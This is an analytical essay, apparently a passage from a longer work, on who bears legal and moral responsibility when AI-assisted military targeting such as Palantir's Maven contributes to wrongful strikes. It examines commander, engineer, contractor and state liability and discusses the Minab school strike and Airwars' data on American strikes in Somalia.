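The engineer might arguably have that immunity too. Most of the experts at the ICRC's meetings thought that contractors whom a state authorises to fight on its behalf legally become members of its armed forces, even if they never enlist. They would then share a soldier's immunity, but the enemy could attack them at any time.

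In an expert paper for the ICRC (2004), Schmitt thought it highly unlikely that contractors would ever qualify as combatants, because they do not wear uniforms that mark them as combatants, seldom come under military command, and mostly fall outside military discipline. American rules strengthen his argument by barring commanders from directing contractors' work. An enemy could use both views against an engineer who works every night shift in a targeting cell, by treating the engineer as a member of the armed forces when choosing whom to attack and as a civilian when deciding whom to prosecute. The two positions are inconsistent, but a captured engineer would have to persuade the enemy's court of that.

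## Who can be punished or sued after a wrongful strike

Suppose a strike destroys the clinic that an engineer's loosened detector flagged, killing a patient whose family wants someone held responsible. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges, but most war crimes require proof of what the accused knew or intended. The family could sue for damages, which normally requires proving only carelessness. However, American law gives immunity to some of the people closest to the decision.

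### The commander

A commander who knowingly orders an attack on a clinic that is only treating patients commits a war crime directly. Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes under the doctrine of command responsibility. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who murdered thousands of civilians in the Philippines. Critics still object that prosecutors never proved he knew about the murders.

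The best-known modern definition of command responsibility is in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, though neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Prosecutors must show that a crime took place and that the commander had effective control over the people who committed it, meaning a real power to prevent or punish it. The crime must have resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly. The commander must also have known about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it or refer it to the authorities.

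The "should have known" standard makes commanders answerable for their subordinates' crimes, not for errors in a database. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent to attack civilians, which the analyst, the lawyer and the targeting officer lacked if they all believed the clinic was a missile store. The crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires knowledge that the harm will clearly outweigh the military gain, and they would have lacked that too, so the commander had no crime to prevent.

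Courts also judge commanders on what they could know at the time. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, had his troops destroy homes across northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed Soviet forces were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the destruction had reasonably looked necessary to him, though it convicted him on others. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, mistook him for a bomber, and killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes and confirmation bias but no breach of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

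The military can discipline its members for an honest mistake even when criminal law does not punish it. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Military investigators concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Kate Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, writes that the military punished 12 of the 16 people involved, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to loss of command. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.

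A commander who knows how often the software is wrong will find it harder to claim an honest belief. With the loose threshold in the earlier example, about 61% of flagged objects were harmless. A commander who knew that and ordered strikes on flagged objects without further checks would be taking an obvious risk every time. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter and requires the accused to be aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Prosecutors could argue that someone who approves a hundred such strikes is practically certain to hit dozens of harmless places, but no court seems to have ruled on that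 argument.

The family could not sue the commander for carelessness, because since 1988 a federal law has replaced the individual with the US government as the defendant in ordinary negligence suits over official duties. American officers could once be made to pay personally for wartime mistakes. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain, George Little, liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had followed orders in good faith.

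### The engineer

Engineers do not approve strikes, so prosecutors would normally have to charge an engineer with aiding somebody else's crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the special court for Sierra Leone convicted people who knew their help would assist a crime and whose help had a substantial effect on it. The Sierra Leone court applied that standard in 2013 when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. The Rome Statute sets a stricter standard, requiring the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

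In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men, including a technician, from a firm that supplied Zyklon B, the gas the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. It sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy to death because they knew how the SS was using the gas. It acquitted the gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn, after the court's legal adviser asked whether a man in his junior position could have influenced or prevented the supply. An embedded engineer with access to the settings would find it harder to claim a lack of influence, but could still claim a lack of knowledge.

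In the clinic case, the engineer is almost certainly not guilty of aiding a crime. The cell believed it was striking a missile store, so there was no crime to aid, and choosing a setting carelessly is not knowing assistance. The result changes if an officer asks the engineer to remove the clinic's blue outline before the lawyer looks at the map, and the engineer realises why. The engineer then knows that removing it will assist a crime, which meets the older tribunals' standard. Under the Rome Statute, the outcome could depend on whether the engineer also shares the purpose or only wants to keep the job.

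In a civil suit, who employs the engineer matters more than what the engineer typed. The 1988 law protects federal employees, including uniformed programmers, but not contractors. A family could therefore sue a company engineer for a change that a sergeant could make without risking a suit. The family would probably sue the company too, because it has more money than the engineer and employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

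### The company

Contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity, but they can have a defence if they did what the government told them to. The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) reviews the two rulings behind this defence. In *Yearsley* (1940), a company built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders, and the work washed away part of a landowner's property. The court ruled that the company did not have to pay. In *Boyle* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The court held that a manufacturer of military equipment has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of the dangers.

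Companies also rely on an exception that Congress wrote for the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' carelessness, but not over the combatant activities of its forces in wartime. Lower courts extended the exception to contractors. The closest case to a targeting error is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). In 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing, but the crew thought it was descending towards them. Families sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, and a federal appeals court dismissed both claims.

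*Hencely* narrowed that protection. In 2016, a Taliban member who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor at Bagram air base in Afghanistan built a suicide bomb there, killing five people and wounding 17. Army investigators primarily blamed Fluor, for letting him borrow tools he did not need and walk around unescorted for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The appeals court threw out the case because Fluor was working with the military in a war zone. The Supreme Court revived it 6–3 in April 2026. The majority held that the wartime setting does not by itself block a suit when the government neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct.

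Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, compared Fluor's contract to one for an air conditioner. If the government specifies how much cooling it wants but not how to build the machine, the manufacturer must still build it safely. The table applies that reasoning to the clinic.

| How the detector came to have a loose threshold | Company's likely defence |
|---|---|
| The command ordered that exact setting after the company warned about false alarms | Strong, because the suit attacks the military's own decision |
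| The command allowed a range, and the engineer chose a value within it | Arguable, since the command approved the range but not the value |
| The contract asked for launcher detection and did not mention thresholds | Weak, like the air conditioner |
| The engineer went outside the command's range | Very weak, like Fluor's |

These are predictions, because no court has applied *Hencely* to targeting software. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, one commentator similarly said contractors will need a "close link" between the disputed conduct and a specific federal policy. It may also matter that the Pentagon buys Maven as a service, because the *Hencely* majority pointed out that *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment and that the Defense Department had told contractors in 2008 not to expect the same protection for other work.

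Companies can also invoke the political question doctrine, under which judges refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In 1998 President Clinton ordered a missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied these links and asked a federal court to declare the strike unlawful. In *El-Shifa* (2010), the appeals court in Washington refused because it would have had to judge whether the president had chosen the right target. A supplier could make the same argument if the family's case depended on showing that the commander should not have attacked. The family would do better to argue only that the company broke its own testing procedure. In Hencely's suit, the appeals court had found that a jury could decide the negligence claims without judging whether military decisions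 were reasonable.

That separation may not hold up at trial. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, expected Fluor to blame the Army for hiring the bomber, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. A software supplier would have every reason to do the same, arguing that the analysts should have spotted the clinic. Such a trial could be the closest the family gets to an explanation, but the government can ask judges to keep state secrets out of a case, which sometimes ends it.

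The contractor defences also give a company good reason to get a clear order before it changes a setting, which is what a careful commander should want. But the clearer the order, the stronger the company's defence against the family's claim, and the family cannot sue the government instead.

### The Abu Ghraib detainees and CACI

In 2008, Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib filed 20 claims against CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators to the prison in 2003 and 2004. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026), the only claims left after 16 years of litigation were conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. CACI used most of the defences described above and also argued that the Army had controlled its interrogators and should answer for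 them. A first trial in spring 2024 ended in a hung jury. In November 2024 a second jury found CACI liable and awarded each of three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million.

Palantir might find it harder to argue that the Army controlled its engineer. Pentagon rules forbid commanders to direct contractors' work, so if the company blamed the major for directing the engineer, it would be describing an arrangement that breaks those rules.

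An appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026. The detainees had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in federal courts. In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not use that law to recognise modern human rights claims. It left open only claims that match three eighteenth-century wrongs: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing ambassadors' rights. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the detainees replied that CACI had behaved like pirates, because it had pursued profit through cruelty, without a government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign state.

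In *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit reversed itself on 28 August and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to reinstate the award, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a 30 November announcement by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them. They argue that *Cisco* left room for their claims. After 18 years of litigation, CACI owes them nothing unless the justices take the case and agree.

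CACI had sued the United States to make it pay any damages, but the court dismissed that claim as moot once there were no damages to pay. A ruling on the claim might have shown how far a contractor can make the military it worked for cover damages.

The clinic family would not need the 1789 law, which was poorly suited to negligence claims anyway. Foreigners can sue an American company in federal court for ordinary negligence, the kind of claim Hencely brought. But both sides in his case relied on South Carolina law, and a judge might instead decide a foreign family's claim under the law of the place where the clinic stood.

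### The state

Under international law, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, makes a warring state liable to pay compensation if its forces break the rules of land warfare. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, set out the general principle that a state must make full reparation when it breaks an obligation. Under the same principles, a state is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction. A government therefore cannot escape a claim by blaming its software supplier, particularly when its own aircraft dropped the bomb.

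The issue would be whether American forces did everything feasible to check the target, and the family would not have to prove criminal intent. If the forces did, and the clinic had moved into an empty barracks that morning, there may have been no breach. If the no-strike list had been wrong for years, the case against the state would be much stronger, whatever the people in the cell believed.

Such a claim is hard to enforce. It belongs to the victims' government, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general agreement in the 1980s and later ended the 1955 treaty that Iran had used to bring cases. American courts cannot hear such claims either, because the 1946 act excludes wartime combat and harm in a foreign country.

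States sometimes pay even when no court has ordered them to. Iran took the Flight 655 case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1996 the United States settled for $131.8 million without admitting liability. Of that, $61.8 million was for the victims' families. After Kunduz, the Pentagon paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians whom American forces harm. These payments reach people whom no court would help, but officials decide whether to make them, and families cannot appeal a refusal.

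### "That's not our role"

In a 2026 BBC interview republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, called AI platforms like Maven "instrumental" to American management of the Iran war. But he said that responsibility for using their output must stay "with the military organisation". When the BBC asked about commanders who might press their staff to approve recommendations without checking them, he replied that military customers decide who makes which decision and that this is "not our role".

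There is a good argument for holding commanders responsible rather than suppliers. Commanders see intelligence that a supplier's staff mostly cannot, know what the operation is for, and can reject any recommendation. Voters can remove the politicians who appoint them. A company that had to answer for strikes would reasonably want a say in them, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that officials would strongly object. Sharing the blame could also make officers less careful, since a commander who can blame the detector has less reason to question it. Rifle makers, similarly, are not expected to answer for where an army points its rifles.

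But Palantir's engineers may do the equivalent of adjusting a rifle's sights during the battle, which a rifle maker does not do. Mosley's statement that a human "makes the ultimate decision" is true of the approval, but it doesn't cover how buildings are chosen to appear on the screen. He added that this was "the current set-up", which can change. Janes reports trials in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Palantir also does not always leave policy to its customers. *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (Prospect, 2025) reports Mosley saying that the company would not bid for work on the British government's digital identity scheme, because of his personal concerns and a problem "on a corporate level". If Palantir can turn down a lawful government programme, it can also refuse to release an untested detector.

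The larger difficulty is that the Pentagon, as the customer, has not accepted the role Mosley gives it. When the BBC asked who would be responsible if something went wrong with a system like Maven, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

### Operators set up to fail

Devitt argues that the people who use targeting software are likely to take the blame for failures that others built into it. Armies usually explain a wrongful killing by pointing to a "bad apple", who meant to do it, or a "mad apple", who had a mental breakdown. She adds the "cooked apple", a conscientious person whose institution makes good judgement nearly impossible. One example would be the analyst who has 24 seconds to assess a flagged building and cannot see why the software flagged it.

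She builds on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who in 2013 divided unintended civilian deaths into genuine accidents, deaths that result from an army's routine procedures, and deaths that planners foresee and accept. Crawford argued that armies classify too many deaths from routine procedures as accidents. If a loose threshold leads to six mistaken recommendations a night, each one may look like bad luck, but the nightly total results from the threshold.

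Devitt argues that a person deserves blame only if they understood the situation, could have acted differently and were free to decide. Someone misinformed by others is not to blame unless they kept themselves ignorant. Her main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car's software kept reclassifying her. Uber had made the car's safety alerts less sensitive because they distracted the test drivers, and the year before it had cut the crew from two people to one. The driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

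The driver did wrong, as Devitt accepts, since someone watching the road could have stopped the car. But Devitt argues that Uber should have planned for inattention, because researchers have known since the Second World War that people stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that seldom fails. She slightly overstates her case when she writes that there was no liability against Uber, since the company settled with Herzberg's family within weeks, but it was the driver who got a criminal record.

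Devitt finds a similar pattern in Palantir's marketing of its AI platform for defence. In a demonstration video, the company promises guardrails and a secure record of what operators do, but Devitt could not find public guidance on how operators should check the language model's output. Such a record would help an inquiry, but if it captures every click and not the choices that shaped what the operator saw, it will mostly contain evidence about the operator.

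She proposes interviewing operators before an army adopts a system, asking at which points they felt responsible, free to use their own judgement, and able to make the decision. The answers could show that a step exists only on paper. But they describe feelings, and the artillery targeter who described pressing "Accept" again and again might honestly report being in control. It would be useful to check the answers by timing how long people spend on each target and planting known errors to see who catches them.

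Civil courts already have ways to divide responsibility, but the military's immunity from suit distorts the results. Suppose a jury values the family's loss at $2 million and finds the military 70% at fault and the company 30%. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the company pays $600,000 and the family cannot recover the other $1.4 million, because it cannot sue the military. In a state where any party at fault is liable for the whole loss, the company may pay all $2 million, including the part that the commander's mistake caused.

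### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that in some cases nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias, who named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that people are responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can predict and control it, and that the makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully do either.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits what would be a war crime if a person did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and the more freely it chooses, the less they control it. The commander did not pick the target either. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use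 such weapons.

A person approves Maven's recommendations, so Sparrow's argument does not apply to it directly. The argument comes closer to applying when that person has little time and cannot see how the software reached its answer, because they then lack some of the knowledge and control that would justify blaming them.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow by comparing weapons to bridges. Public authorities decide how reliable a bridge must be, engineers must build it to that standard, and users must respect its weight limit. If it collapses, somebody has usually failed in one of those duties. If nobody has, the collapse was an accident that a reasonable standard could not rule out, and it is not morally puzzling that nobody is to blame.

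By the same reasoning, several people have a duty towards the clinic. The command should set limits for the detector, the company should test within them, the engineer should explain to the major what a looser setting will do, the analyst should check the building against recent records, and the commander should allow enough time for all this. The duties overlap, so one person's failure does not excuse another's. An engineer cannot excuse an error by saying the analyst should have caught it, because both are there in case either misses something.

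I find no full answer to the gap in overlapping duties unless the checks behind them are independent.

Suppose an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer each miss one wrong target in ten. If they work from separate evidence, all three will miss the same wrong target only once in a thousand times. If they look at the same screen, with the same record missing, all three may miss it one time in ten. In that case each has done the job as the headquarters designed it, and most of the blame falls on whoever decided that all three could rely on one screen.

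Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed a simpler way to close the gap, in which a senior person agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The family would then know who is responsible, and the volunteer might insist on better testing. But unless the volunteer could also change the software or stop its use, the arrangement would punish them for events outside their control, which is the same unfairness Devitt describes, only for someone of higher rank.

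## What inquiries into the Minab and Somalia strikes show

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American military files still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. The case resembles the imaginary clinic, except that real agencies and commanders supplied the data and approved the target, respectively, and an American general has investigated what they did.

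### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published about four months later, pieces together the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was one of more than 30 of that name for families close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and other state institutions, though other local children also attended. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, staff phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was coming. He heard the explosions ten minutes after he drove off.

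The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. A Bloomberg investigation in September cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, and says that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit.

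Estimates of the death toll differ. By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies, and state media soon reported 168 dead. In July CNN gave the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*), whereas the Associated Press treats 168 as the total. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm in war, spent months matching names and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents who each lost at least one child. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on names. It suggests that 168 was the total, since a toll of 168 children would mean that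 its researchers had missed 45 of them.

### Who was supposed to catch the error

Reporters have described six failures, nearly all from anonymous officials.

| Reported failure | Whose job it was | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The target data labelled the school as military | The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the armed forces develop targets | The New York Times |
| Nobody checked the old data against recent images | Intelligence and targeting staff at US Central Command, which ran the war | The New York Times |
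| An analyst noticed the school in 2019, but the note stayed in a separate system | Whoever was responsible for connecting the systems, whom no report identifies | Erfan, citing Bloomberg |
| Commanders bypassed warnings that the data was old | Senior commanders, unnamed | Cohen |
| No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had cut the teams | Erfan, citing Bloomberg |
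| Staff expected Maven to point out stale intelligence, and it did not | Central Command's staff, and whoever decided what Maven should check | Erfan, citing Bloomberg |

The building had looked like a school for years. The wall between it and the base dates from 2015, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New York Times found that the watchtowers were gone and that three public entrances had opened. The asphalt also had a sports field painted on it, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to the Iranian navy.

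When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with newer images from NGA. Officials told the Times that staff sometimes skip this step in the opening days of a war. Haste is a weaker excuse for a naval base, which does not move and which planners had known about for more than a decade. If comparing old and new images took an hour per target, 25 analysts could have checked all of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day within a five-day week. The hour is a guess, and the order for a large assault came only in late February, but the two agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the combatant commands.

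An analyst did notice the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database, according to Bloomberg. A US official told the Associated Press much the same, adding that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. From the published accounts, the analyst seems to have done the job properly. Somebody else had to enter the finding in the database or build a link to transfer it automatically, and the accounts do not specify whose task that was.

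The bypassed warnings are the clearest case of a decision by identifiable people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources said that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. By their account, the alerts were about old data on many Iranian targets and did not single out the school. The commanders would therefore have known that some of the targets they approved were probably wrong, without knowing which, and would find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

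Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake" in March, before anyone had reported the warnings. It argued that American forces had plainly not taken every feasible precaution, and that investigators should ask what those responsible knew or should have known about the school. It called on the United States to publish the findings and to discipline or prosecute those at fault.

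Hegseth's cuts removed another check. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, a critic of the policy who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date. An up-to-date list would have helped only if somebody had added the school, but a reviewer dedicated to looking for civilians would have had a good chance of noticing a painted sports field.

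### What Maven did, and Palantir's reply

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or data-crunching programs had caused the error, and that new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. By September, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on Maven among the causes. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of Bloomberg's report, says in its headline that Palantir's AI was behind the strike, and Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blames AI. But the articles themselves report that excessive use of Maven contributed, along with faulty intelligence and old images.

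These accounts are compatible. The building's label came from Defense Intelligence Agency data, so the strike did not require a detector to mistake a school for a barracks. But staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some people at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the American strikes on the Kunduz hospital and on the aid worker's car in Kabul, mistakes that did not depend on Maven.

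Maven's presence cannot by itself explain what happened in Minab. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which leaves few strikes without it for comparison.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The claim about the data is sound, since the data belonged to the government. Whether Maven should have identified deficiencies depends on what the Pentagon had ordered and what users had been led to expect, and neither is public. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". The company could evidently build such a check, but this does not show that it had a duty to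 build one earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs.

These reports trace the error through the Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command's staff, the senior commanders and Hegseth's cuts. Palantir appears only as the supplier of the software. None of the reports places a company engineer in the events that led to the strike, so there is no public basis for blaming an engineer for the deaths in Minab.

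The absence of engineers from the reports is weak evidence that they had no part in the strike. Cohen says that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and does not mention interviews with contractors. Engineers could have affected the strike in at least two ways. They may have decided whether Maven's screens would show the age of a record and the alerts from the target-development platform. They may also have trained Central Command's staff to use the system, as company engineers helped do at the 18th Airborne Corps, and may not have told the staff that it did not look for stale data. An inquiry that never asked who did these things would identify only officers and analysts as involved.

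### An inquiry that has not reported

After a strike, the military assesses the damage in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. Staff completed both within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, use all the relevant images and intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Central Command had not ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

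A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation, announced in March under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency's review, because the case needed a body with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. This is reasonable, since the agency had supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of the sources replied that both could have gone ahead, and that the agency's review would have given the investigators evidence without deciding who was at fault.

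The other explanation is political. One source told Cohen that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment by the same agency contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The White House and Hegseth were angry, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. His dismissal, the only one in Cohen's account, was unrelated to Minab.

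The investigating general submitted findings to Central Command in April. The command had commissioned the investigation, and its own officers had produced the coordinates, so an organisation under investigation now controls the report. The US official said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. According to Cohen's sources, the command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid a similar error.

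Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon for information. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth to ask about civilian casualties and AI's role in choosing targets. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had gone wrong, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another public demand on 13 July. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, said in the summer that he did not think the United States was responsible, and then told Fox News that a mistake by American forces was possible. O'Connor reported on 26 November that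 the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

The Pentagon has been quicker in other cases. It accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike of August 2021 and described the operation in less than a month. Even under Hegseth, the department accepted in August 2026, in an annual report required by Congress, that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

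After an earlier mistaken strike, the CIA punished people who had only supplied the target's location. In 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, the agency used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The strike killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress within months that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched, and the agency later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. In the Minab case, the officers and analysts have explained themselves to a general, but nobody outside the Pentagon has been able to judge the explanation, and none of the reports mentions a penalty for anyone.

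### Somalia before and after Maven

The Minab reports concern a single strike, but Airwars has tried to look at many, using its records of American strikes in Somalia. In December 2017 the US military brought Maven's detection software to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published with The Intercept on 18 November, takes that date from Katrina Manson's book and compares the two years before it with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures. The last column and the deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

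| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, but Airwars recorded 79. Of the 54 extra deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. The link between those 35 deaths and the number of strikes does not rule out a role for Maven, because the programme was meant to find more targets faster. Shabibi points out that a rise in strikes is consistent with that aim.

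The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31. Four more harmful strikes in the earlier period would have made the rates about equal, so the difference could be due to chance.

Shabibi acknowledges that other things changed in the same years. In 2017 Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without new software.

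The order of events also weakens the comparison. Amnesty International found that strikes surged in April 2017, after the declaration and about eight months before Maven arrived (Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*). Airwars data cited by The War Horse show 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts use the same definitions, roughly two-thirds of the 64 "before" strikes took place in 2017, and most of those probably followed the change of rules. A fairer test would compare April to December 2017 with the months just after Maven arrived, because the same rules applied in both periods, although the numbers would be small. It would also help to know how often the software was in use, because the special operators in Somalia disconnected it for a time and some of the 153 strikes may not have involved it.

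The counts depend on which strikes a researcher includes. The study's minimum is 104 civilian deaths over four years. The minimum in Airwars' own dataset, *US Forces in Somalia*, is 91 for the entire campaign from 2007 to late 2025. The difference is probably because the study includes alleged strikes, while the dataset covers only those that the United States declared or probably carried out. Airwars built its records partly on nine years of work by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and added thousands of sources, mostly Somali media and social media. If Somali outlets reported more strikes as the campaign grew, some of the increase would come from better reporting.

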